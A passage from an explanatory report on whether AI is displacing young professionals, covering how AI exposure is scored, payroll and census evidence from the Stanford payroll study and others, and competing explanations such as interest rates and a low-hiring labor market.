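# Which professionals is AI helping and which is it displacing? The early evidence, with junior coders and junior lawyers as cases

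## How AI's effect on jobs is measured

The Stanford University study *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found in payroll records that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap among younger workers.

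AI here mostly means large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to write prose and computer code on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was the first to reach a mass audience, and most studies compare data from before and after that month. To measure the effect on jobs, researchers have to decide which jobs the technology could affect, find records of who holds them, and choose what to compare them with. Studies have made these choices differently, which explains part of the dispute about young workers.

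### Tasks and jobs

A job consists of many tasks, and AI may be able to do only some of them. For example, a language model can grade homework for a teacher but cannot manage the classroom, according to a March 2026 labor-market study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Economists therefore first ask which tasks AI can do, and then what that means for the occupation. For the United States, they take the list of tasks from O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that describes nearly 19,000 tasks across about 900 occupations.

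When AI makes a task faster, the employer decides what happens to the job. Suppose ten software developers each spend two days a week writing tests for their code, and an AI tool cuts that to half a day. The firm gains fifteen working days a week, the labor of three people. It can keep all ten and build more software, in which case AI has helped them. It can dismiss three. Or it can wait until three resign and leave their posts empty. Then nobody has lost a job to AI, but three graduates who would have been hired are not. Displacement means that people have less work because AI does it, so it includes both the dismissals and the hiring that never happens. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, point out in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026) that the same tool lowers employment if customers want only a little more software at a lower price, and can raise it if they want much more.

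Dismissals are easier to find in statistics than jobs left unfilled. A dismissal adds to separations, the count of everyone who leaves a job for any reason, while a firm that stops replacing people who leave reduces only the count of new hires. Unemployment figures can also miss a fall in hiring. Surveys record an unemployed person's last occupation, so researchers cannot place a graduate who has never had a job in either the group exposed to AI or the unexposed group.

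### Scoring exposure

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Most employment studies use scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers counted a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could do this, one half if someone would first have to build extra software around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks.

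An occupation with 20 tasks, 6 of which a chatbot alone can speed up and 8 of which need the extra software, scores (6 + 0.5 × 8) / 20 = 0.5. In most of their analyses, Eloundou and colleagues also give double weight to the tasks that O\*NET marks as core. If the first 6 tasks were core and the other 14 supplementary, the score would be (2 × 6 + 0.5 × 8) / (2 × 6 + 14) = 16 / 26, or about 0.62.

The one-half weight is a judgment call that greatly affects the results. With no credit for software-dependent tasks, the occupation in the example drops to 0.3; with full credit, it rises to 0.7. Based on the study's human ratings, 2.3% of occupations score 0.5 or higher when only direct exposure counts, 21.6% with the half weight and 47.3% with the full weight. In *Who Counts as Exposed*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) built a new index from seven recent models and found that most of its disagreement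 with the 2023 scores was over software-dependent tasks. Their usage-adjusted index has fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores with the half weight, but more when only direct exposure counts. They think no data can settle which weight is right.

Eloundou and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish AI that assists workers from AI that displaces them, so a job can score high whether AI makes its workers more productive or replaces them.

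Many of the exposure scores come from an early version of GPT-4, which graded the tasks before coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex existed. *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026) reports that when Yin and colleagues (2026) gave the same instructions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, the three models' labels matched on only 57 to 73% of tasks, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) take this spread as a sign that the instructions were fitted to GPT-4. Results also varied widely in a British study, *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), where the share of jobs with exposure above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on which of nine models did the rating.

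Rankings of occupations by AI exposure hold up better than the exposure levels themselves. *What Jobs Can AI Learn* uses its own scoring rules with three newer models, and all three rank computing occupations highest and construction lowest. This is somewhat reassuring because most employment studies use only the ranking, sorting occupations into five groups, or quintiles, from least to most exposed. Many studies single out the top quintile, while the Stanford study's headline figures count the top two together as exposed. The quintiles need not contain equal numbers of workers. In the payroll sample, the top quintile had 38.3% of employment in November 2022 and the bottom one had 6.4%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

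Measures that give each occupation a single score are also less useful for studying beginners, because a trainee and a twenty-year veteran get the same score. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) instead scores individual job advertisements, and finds that exposure to AI differs by seniority within an occupation and changes over time.

### Scores from actual use

Since early 2025, Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, which is based on what people do with its chatbot. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had Claude match a million conversations to O\*NET tasks. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 37.2% of the conversations, though such occupations employ only 3.4% of American workers. Only about 4% of occupations showed use across three-quarters or more of their tasks. The index also separates automation,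 in which the person hands over the task (43% of use), from complementary use, in which the person works on it with the model's help (57%). The 2023 scores lack this distinction, which bears directly on whether AI is helping workers or replacing them.

People use language models for much less work than the models could help with. By the 2023 scores, language models could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations. Anthropic found that Claude covered 33% of it in practice, on a measure that gives full weight to automating a task and half weight to assisting a worker.

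Data from one chatbot also give an incomplete picture. Programmers favor Claude, and Crane and Soto cite a figure showing that computer programming accounts for only 4.2% of prompts to ChatGPT, OpenAI's rival product. The first Claude data left out business customers. It can also be unclear whether a question is for work, since one about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone on a diet. Lawyers, who rank fairly low on the 2023 scores anyway, may do much of their AI work in specialist legal products that Claude's data don't cover. The two kinds of measure are also not fully independent. Mouchel and colleagues point out that Anthropic's coverage figure counts a task as zero if Eloundou and colleagues rated it zero, however often people use Claude for it.

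Crane and Soto compared the two measures directly. For each one, they took the highest-ranked occupations until these covered about a fifth of American employment. Only about half the workers in one group were also in the other. The measures agree on about 81% of all employment, mostly because both leave it out of the top group, but nearly one worker in five is labeled differently depending on the measure. The choice hardly matters for coders, whom Crane and Soto define as workers in any programming-intensive occupation, most numerously software developers. More than 98% of them fall in the top group on both measures. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Crane and Soto chose to study coders partly after seeing the Claude data. But the 2023 scores, which played no part in that choice, put 99.5% of coders in the top group.

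### The records of who works where

ADP runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The Stanford study follows a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, month by month. The sample is big enough to track 22-to-25-year-olds in a single occupation, which the government's monthly survey cannot do reliably. But it overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI, and because the set of firms is fixed, it misses graduates who join new start-ups. The firms are anonymous, so nobody can look up which of them use AI.

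The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, is public, covers the whole country, and includes people with and without jobs. But it has few respondents in narrow groups such as 23-year-old programmers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the results for such groups very noisy. Anthropic estimates that even with all ages combined, unemployment among workers exposed to AI would have to rise about one percentage point more than among other workers before the difference showed up in the survey.

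The American Community Survey is a much larger, annual Census Bureau survey. It shows employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile falling only about 2 points behind the least exposed from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. The 2-point gap could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced the difference between the two sources mainly to education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the sources nearly match, at 21 and 23 points. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the 2024 survey to count immigrants better, and it advises against comparing totals across years, as employment trends do.

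The Census Bureau's hiring records come from the wage reports that employers file every quarter. The Bureau links these reports by Social Security number, so researchers can follow people from one employer to the next, with a lag of four to six months, according to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). The public tables, called the *Quarterly Workforce Indicators*, break the data down by industry, place, age and education, but not by occupation. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, therefore had to assign exposure scores to whole industries within each state, so a bank's junior programmers and tellers get the same score.

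Online job postings show what employers ask for, including tasks and years of experience, but not every posting leads to a hire. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports that postings now lead to fewer hires than they used to. Professional profiles on networking sites give job titles, employers and dates, so researchers can follow careers inside named firms. People write these profiles themselves, and not everyone has one or keeps it current.

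The source for lawyers is narrower. About ten months after graduation, American law schools ask each class what work it has found, and the National Association for Law Placement compiles the answers. These surveys count first jobs by type and size of employer, but they don't record whether the employer uses AI and don't cover later jobs.

### Why a gap that opens after 2022 is not proof

The standard method compares employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after late 2022. In the figures at the start of this section, young people's employment fell to 0.89 of its earlier level in exposed occupations and rose to 1.10 in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. This is a relative decline, which can happen even when employment in exposed occupations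 is growing, if it grows faster in the others.

The 19% measures AI's effect only if the exposed occupations would also have grown by 10% without AI, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of workers with unexposed workers, using data from the three months before ChatGPT came out. The exposed group earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them held graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group. Anything that hurt well-paid office work after 2022 but spared kitchens and repair shops would produce the same pattern in the data. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and technology firms slowed their hiring that year and the next.

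The gap may also have begun before AI could have caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a pre-trend, a difference that was already developing before the event under study. Exposed occupations gained ground early in the pandemic but had been losing it since about the middle of 2020. Using ChatGPT's release as the starting date is also partly a matter of convenience, because programmers had AI coding tools before then and many firms took much longer to respond. Crane and Soto reran their analysis without 2022 and 2023 to make sure that their result did not depend on that date.

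AI can also affect employment in the less exposed occupations used for comparison. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations would each have employed 100 young workers, but five workers take less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones. The counts become 95 and 105, a relative decline of nearly 10%, though nobody is out of work. Conversely, if AI slowed hiring equally in all occupations, the comparison would show no effect.

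To account for an industry's overall growth or decline, Crane and Soto estimate what coder employment would have been if coders had kept their share of the workforce in every industry. If an industry's employment grows by 3% and its coders by 1%, the industry's overall growth cannot explain the two-point gap. The Stanford study compares younger workers with older ones, since a slump in demand for an occupation should affect 45-year-olds as well as 23-year-olds. This comparison is a good argument against causes that affect a whole occupation, but a weak one against causes that affect beginners, such as a general hiring freeze or remote work that makes them harder to train.

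Adjusting for education is trickier. One reason to adjust is that graduates may have had troubles after the pandemic that had nothing to do with AI. But AI is especially good at codified knowledge, the kind that people write down and teach in courses, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report the estimate both ways and treat the two as the ends of a range. Other researchers compare firms that adopt AI with firms that do not, which comes closer to isolating AI's effect. However, firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that were going to hire fewer juniors anyway may be more likely to adopt it.

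## The view that AI is reducing entry-level hiring

On this view, employers are recruiting fewer beginners because they now use AI for work beginners used to do. Experienced staff keep their jobs. Firms don't need to dismiss many juniors either, because young people change jobs often and a firm can shrink its junior ranks by not replacing those who leave.

People who hold this view disagree about the size of the effect. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite his forecast at the start of their Stanford payroll study, but claim only that their own results are consistent with AI having begun to affect entry-level employment.

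Beginners can be expected to feel the effect first because of the tasks they do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, lists retrieving, summarizing, scheduling and formatting information as the work that AI reaches first, and firms give much of this work to new recruits because it takes little experience. A senior colleague can also check it quickly, whether a trainee or a program did it. If a finance department takes on six trainees a year who spend half their time on such tasks, and AI does that half, three trainees can cover the rest. The managers who review the work lose nothing and may get more done. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, and add that AI may replace what people learn in courses more easily than what they learn on the job.

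If this account is right, employment should fall among young workers and hold up among older ones in the same occupations. The gap should widen as more firms use AI tools, and come more from reduced hiring than from dismissals. The Stanford study is the main evidence for the view because its payroll records are detailed enough to check all of these predictions.

### How the Stanford study works

Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the first version of their paper in August 2025 and the current one in August 2026, with data to June 2026. They include only firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021, so that a company joining or leaving ADP isn't mistaken for one hiring or laying off workers. They count full-time employees under 70, group them by age and by their occupation's quintile of AI exposure, and track each group's monthly headcount relative to November 2022.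 For comparisons with pre-pandemic years, they use a smaller set of firms with records going back to January 2018.

The largest occupations in the most exposed quintile include customer service representatives, accountants, human resources specialists, software developers and receptionists. Those in the least exposed quintile include warehouse laborers, housekeepers, forklift operators and home health aides. The headline figure compares the two most exposed quintiles with the other three, which also include nurses, electricians, cooks and retail salespeople. It therefore mostly compares office jobs with non-office jobs.

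ADP has no job title for about 30% of the workers in the sample. Where they can, the researchers fill the gap with the worker's last known job or, failing that, the next one. This changes the size of the result but not the pattern, and they conclude that the method does not drive their findings. With the gaps filled, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile was 12% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. When the researchers instead leave out everyone without a title, it was 8% lower.

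### What the 19% measures

The 19% shortfall combines a fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations with a rise in less exposed ones. For every 100 young workers these firms employed in exposed occupations in November 2022, they employed 89 in June 2026. They would have employed 110 if those occupations had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Of the 21 missing workers, eleven are an actual drop in headcount. The other ten reflect growth that occurred only in the less exposed occupations, so nearly half of the shortfall depends on the assumption that office jobs would otherwise have grown as fast as nursing, cooking and warehouse work.

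Growth in other occupations offset only part of the decline in exposed ones. For every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 57 were in exposed occupations and 43 were in others. By June 2026 there were about 51 and 47, so the age group had shrunk by about 2%. Every older age group grew over the same period, and the 35-to-40-year-olds grew by 11%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured the change in employment in each of more than 600 occupations and compared the exposure quintiles within each age group. The table gives the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the more exposed quintiles and the least exposed one, for firms with records since 2018.

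| Age | Second most exposed quintile | Most exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −14.5 | −17.9 |
| 26–30 | −6.4 | −4.8 |
| 31–34 | −4.5 | −1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 41–49 | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| 50 and over | +1.5 | −0.9 |

In the most exposed quintile, only the youngest group's gap is statistically significant. Among these youngest workers, the middle quintile is 1.3 points behind the least exposed quintile, and the second least exposed is 3.9 points ahead of it. The problem is therefore confined to the top two quintiles rather than growing steadily with exposure.

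The divide between young and experienced workers is less sharp than the headline finding suggests. In the larger set of firms, those with records since 2021, workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed quintile are 7.4 points behind, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also finds faint signs of the same pattern in workers up to age 34. Aging may explain part of this. Someone a firm did not hire at 23 in 2023 is also missing from its 26-year-olds in 2026, so the gap would move up the age groups over time even if firms cut only entry-level hiring.

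The decline is spread over many occupations. About 60% of the occupations least exposed to AI added young workers between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 30% of the most exposed. Employment has fallen among young customer service workers as well as young software developers, and leaving out all computer occupations barely changes the gap between more and less exposed occupations. In exposed occupations, employment has fallen more steeply on average for young women than for young men.

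Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. They cannot see which firms use AI, but they know which state each worker is in, so they sorted the states into four tiers by Claude use relative to the size of the labor force. Employment of these young workers fell by about 19% in the top tier and fell least in the bottom tier. This is what one would expect if AI were the cause, but it is weak evidence because states where people use Claude heavily probably also have more technology and finance jobs, and those industries may have had other problems.

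### Why the headline changed from 13% to 19%

The August 2025 version of the study gave a relative decline of 13%, the November 2025 version 16%, and the August 2026 version 19%. The first two figures come from a different calculation than the third, so the three don't track one measure over time.

The 13% and 16% figures are adjusted for what happens to each firm. Suppose an insurer has a bad year and cuts its young staff by 10% in every kind of job. If young people in exposed occupations work at such firms more often than other young people do, a simple comparison will count the firms' bad years as an effect of AI exposure. The adjusted calculation avoids this by comparing groups inside the same firm in the same month, such as the insurer's young claims clerks and its young maintenance workers, so a 10% cut to both groups produces no gap. However, the calculation can use only firms that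 employ young people in several exposure quintiles, and researchers have to decide how many such workers a firm needs to be included.

The adjusted estimates depend heavily on decisions like that one. Between the two versions of the study, the researchers improved how they match ADP's job titles to exposure scores and began to fill in missing titles. They then reran the original calculation on the new data, keeping its rules about firm size. The August 2025 estimate was that young workers in the most exposed quintile were 11.7 log points behind those in the least exposed quintile of the same firm (log points are close to percentages when changes are small). On the new data the gap is 5.3 log points, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four. The estimate for the second most exposed quintile rose from 10.5 to 12.8. With looser rules that let in more small firms, the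 gaps are 6.8 and 11.3 log points, and neither is likely to be chance.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now lead with the simple comparison because it requires no modeling choices. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also say that the firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to how they are set up, and that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. The new headline number is larger than the old ones, but it is weaker evidence about AI because it doesn't adjust for how each firm was doing. The adjusted results still point the same way, but they are much smaller than the simple gap of about 18 points for the most exposed quintile, which suggests that part of that gap comes from differences between firms. They also show a larger effect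 in the second most exposed quintile than in the most exposed one, which is hard to explain if more exposure means more displacement.

The gap has nonetheless widened when measured the same way each time. The simple comparison gave a shortfall of 15% on data to July 2025 and 19% on data to June 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also publishes a monthly Canaries Dashboard with ADP Research, the payroll company's economics arm. In the dashboard's data, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds shrank by an average of 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release and April 2026, and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. According to Lichtenberg, the decline in the most exposed occupations has sped up, from 2.8% in the year to April 2024 to more than 4% a year since then.

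This persistence is one of the better arguments for the view. When the first version came out, critics attributed the gap to high interest rates, overhiring in the technology industry, remote work and the aftermath of the pandemic. Several of these shocks should fade with time, but the gap has lasted. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Lichtenberg. The cause is still uncertain, though, because a lasting gap could also come from some other lasting change.

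### Fewer hires, not more departures

A group of workers can shrink because more people leave or because fewer join. To separate the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm that did not employ them the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from a firm. They total each over twelve months and divide by the group's headcount at the start.

Suppose firms employ 1,000 young accountants in January, and over the year 400 join and 380 leave. The hiring rate is 40%, the separation rate is 38%, and employment grows by 20. In a later year that also starts with 1,000, 290 join and 330 leave. Employment falls by 40, even though fewer people lost or quit their jobs than in the first year.

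The ADP records show the same pattern as this invented example. Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022, in every age group and at every level of exposure. Among young workers, the drop in the separation rate was no smaller for highly exposed jobs than for those with the least exposure. If firms had been dismissing unusual numbers of exposed juniors, that rate should have fallen less in the most exposed occupations, or risen. But a gap in hiring did open after 2022 between young workers in more and less exposed occupations.

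The researchers measured two other flows that could explain the result and found that neither had changed enough to matter. Workers leave the age group when they turn 26, even if they keep their jobs, and some move from an exposed occupation to a less exposed one inside the same firm.

A harder objection is that hiring has slowed almost everywhere, in what economists call a "low hire, low fire" labor market. This slowdown could reduce young employment more in occupations exposed to AI even if AI had no effect. Those occupations more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. A warehouse already has many workers who joined at 18 or 19 and will soon turn 22, but an accounting firm has to recruit nearly all of its 22-year-olds. The same cut in hiring would therefore shrink the accounting firm's young staff more.

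Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they give three reasons to think it does not fully explain their findings. They estimate that firms have cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than this difference in entry ages would produce. They also find a similar gap among young workers in occupations where few people have degrees, and among 18-to-21-year-olds. In both groups, workers enter exposed and less exposed occupations at more similar ages, though the data include fewer 18-to-21-year-olds and their numbers fluctuate more.

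The finding about hiring is limited because firms have fewer jobs to fill when fewer of their staff leave. A 24-year-old who moves between two firms in the sample counts as a separation at the first and a hire at the second, so the hiring rate also falls when young people change employers less often. Sources disagree about whether layoffs play a part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

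### The Census Bureau's hiring records

In *You're (not) Hired*, Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau looked for the same pattern among workers aged 22 to 24, using government records instead of ADP data. Tucker ranked each combination of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio, by its exposure to AI and compared the top fifth with the rest.

In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, statistically adjusted employment of young workers fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring. A few sectors make up most of the top fifth, but Tucker found that higher exposure went with less hiring and lower employment of young workers in most sectors.

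Tucker also compared young workers with older ones in the same industries, which guards against mistaking an industry's slump for an effect on beginners. Relative to older workers, young people's job gains dropped abruptly when ChatGPT was released. Their backfill hires, in which a firm replaces someone who has left, dropped abruptly too, as we would expect if AI is reducing entry-level hiring.

By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, which Tucker attributes to the smaller number of people employed. If an industry with 100 young workers hires 50 a year, its hiring rate is 50%. If it later has 88 young workers and hires 44 a year, the rate is again 50%, but six fewer people get a job each year. A recovered rate may mean that employment has stopped falling, but it does not mean that the lost jobs have come back.

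Tucker's 12% and the Stanford study's 19% measure different things. Tucker covers slightly younger workers, ranks industries instead of occupations, and follows employment only to the middle of 2025. Ranking by industry would tend to hide part of any effect that differs by occupation. Because of these differences, neither figure does much to confirm or refute the other, though the two studies agree on the direction of the change and the role of hiring in it.

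The studies differ on timing, which complicates the view that AI is reducing entry-level hiring. The Stanford gap opened gradually and is still widening. Tucker finds an immediate drop in hires, but few firms were using language models for much of their work in the first months of 2023. Firms may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to do more of the work soon, or something else may have reduced hiring at about the same time. Tucker reports some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, and estimates that interest-rate shocks could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment.

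*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a newer Census Bureau paper, groups graduates by how exposed their college major is to AI, since a graduate's major is known whether or not they find work. Among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026) reports that many are working in retail and food service. If so, some of the young workers missing from exposed occupations have found other jobs, and they may be adding to the growth in the less exposed jobs that the Stanford study uses for comparison.

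### What the Stanford authors do not claim

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive facts, not estimates of AI's causal effect. They see no sign that AI is destroying jobs across the whole economy. They make no forecast, and they warn against applying the size of the ADP gap to the whole country, because the gap is smaller in national surveys.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI is a plausible cause. They point out that the employment gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI kept growing long after interest rates peaked. They also note that the exposed occupations had lost their pandemic gains by late 2022, so the later fall is more than the end of a boom. The declines are largest in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. But they acknowledge that some of the gap appeared before ChatGPT and that it shrinks by about half once they adjust for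 education.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose that ADP supplied the payroll data, supports the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which produced the study, through its corporate affiliate program, and sponsors a separate research project there. ADP may also review the paper before publication to keep confidential information out of it. The researchers do not say that ADP influenced the results. The payroll records are private, so others cannot repeat the analysis from the original data, but the researchers publish the occupation-level results behind their charts, update them every month, and offer their code on request.

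## The view that other causes explain most of the decline

Few economists dispute that young people's job prospects have worsened in occupations that score high on AI exposure. They disagree about how much of this AI caused, because several other things changed for the same jobs at about the same time. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates, remote work became permanent, hiring slowed almost everywhere, and graduates whose studies the pandemic had disrupted began looking for work.

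A cause other than AI could explain most of the decline only if it hurt office workers more than kitchen and warehouse workers, hurt beginners more than their older colleagues, and was still doing both in 2026.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations using the payroll records behind their 19% figure. For each explanation, they sorted occupations by a related characteristic, such as the share of workers with a degree, and then compared similar occupations that were more and less exposed to AI. If the gap in employment growth shrinks, that characteristic may account for some of the apparent effect of AI. The table gives the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles, for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026.

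| Adjusted for | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

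The four estimates in the last two rows are not statistically significant at the usual threshold, though −9.1 comes close. The other estimates are significant.

### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began its steepest series of rate increases in four decades in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that these increases were the main cause of the downturn. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and would benefit if the public believed that AI was not taking young people's jobs. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, published their essay.

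The main evidence for this view is a set of 238 million American job postings. Postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, ranked by the scores the Stanford team uses, peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. Employment would fall some months later, as firms did not replace people who left.

They also doubt that firms could have reacted to ChatGPT so fast. In the version of the Stanford study they examined, almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only begun letting other companies build on the model behind ChatGPT that March, and it did not offer businesses a version with privacy assurances until August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the following six months.

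Rising interest rates would hit the exposed occupations harder because of the industries they are in. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile work in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these sectors the most sensitive to the cost of capital. Job postings for exposed occupations also fell more than other postings in early 2020, too early for generative AI to be the cause.

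In the table, adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity barely changes the gap. The Stanford team used a measure of sensitivity that Iscenko and Curto Millet had suggested, from a 2020 study by other economists. The team found that occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI.

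The nearly identical numbers make this reply look stronger than it is. The 2020 study estimated sensitivity from rate changes before the pandemic, which affected the economy mostly through industries that produce goods. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, add that the study uses broader occupational groups than the AI scores do and combines workers of all ages. The adjustment therefore makes it unlikely that the usual effect of higher rates on builders and factories produced the gap, but it is only weak evidence about how the 2022 increases affected young office workers.

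*You’re (not) Hired* attributes up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline to monetary policy, but it finds no evidence in the Census Bureau's hiring records that rate increases can explain how quickly hiring fell in the most exposed industries. The Stanford gap also kept growing as interest rates stopped rising and then fell.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have conceded part of the argument about timing. When they compared groups of workers within the same firm, the decline became noticeable only in 2024, and they concluded that other causes probably explained at least part of the earlier fall. Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal take a similar view in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from SIEPR, another Stanford institute. They think other factors plausibly drove the fall around 2022, and that a direct effect of AI became more plausible by 2024, when models were better and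 more firms used them. However, the 2024 date comes from an earlier version of the payroll data, and the within-firm estimates have since become smaller and less stable.

### A labor market with little hiring

Higher interest rates can hurt beginners most even if they don't affect beginners' hiring more than anyone else's. Iscenko and Curto Millet show this with simple arithmetic. If an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, and firms hire and dismiss nobody for a year, there are no 22-year-olds at the end of the year, so the 22-to-25 group has shrunk from 400 to 300. The 26-to-30 group still has 500 people, because last year's 25-year-olds have replaced those who turned 31. The freeze applied equally to all ages, but it cut the youngest group by 25% and left the others unchanged.

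In the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), William Rodgers of the bank and Alice Kassens of Roanoke College argue that the "low-hire, low-fire" American labor market protects people who have jobs but makes it hard for newcomers to get a first one. Between April 2023, when the market was at its strongest, and December 2025, the share of 18-to-24-year-olds with a job fell by 2.2 percentage points, while the share among people aged 25 to 64 rose slightly.

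Rodgers and Kassens then tried to divide this fall among five possible causes. Their second post, the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), uses household survey data to compare states and months with different numbers of job openings, factory jobs, foreign-born residents, women in federal jobs, and job ads that require AI skills. The drop in job openings, which reflects the business cycle, explains the most. Growing demand for AI skills still accounts for roughly 45% of the fall in young people's employment rate and a third of the rise in their unemployment rate.

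Rodgers and Kassens count job ads that ask applicants for skills such as machine learning, so the 45% does not measure displacement. They say the count does not show whether firms use AI to automate work, but they think these requirements raise the bar for entry-level jobs.

Their method also works poorly for recent graduates, the group at the center of the dispute. The share of recent graduates with a job fell by 3.2 percentage points, but the five factors together predict a fall of only about 1.1 points. This is partly because the model implies that the loss of factory jobs raised graduates' employment by 2.2 points, which is hard to believe.

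The low-hire account fits the payroll finding that young workers' jobs disappeared through reduced hiring rather than dismissals. Job ads also give it some support. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, ads for junior and senior positions have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and that junior ads stabilized sooner. If firms were using AI in place of beginners, junior ads should have fallen further than senior ones.

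But a general freeze cannot by itself explain why young people's employment fell in exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Exposed jobs depend more on recruiting graduates, which could make a freeze hit them harder, but the Stanford team found a similar gap in occupations where few workers have degrees. The label "low-hire, low-fire" also doesn't explain why firms stopped hiring. Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* is skeptical that AI is to blame, but it describes present conditions as weird and unlike a normal business cycle. Firms could be cautious because credit is expensive, or because they expect software to do some of the work soon.

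### Trouble that began before ChatGPT

If AI-exposed jobs were already declining before November 2022, AI cannot have started the decline. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance claims to look for when the decline began. For each state and month from January 2015 to October 2025, they calculated the "unemployment risk" of each broad occupational group, which is the number of claimants from the group divided by the number of people who work in it.

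Workers in AI-exposed occupations normally face a risk 20 to 80% lower than other workers do. This advantage shrank quickly from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. Risk in the most exposed groups started rising months before ChatGPT's release and then leveled off, whereas one would expect it to accelerate if AI were the cause.

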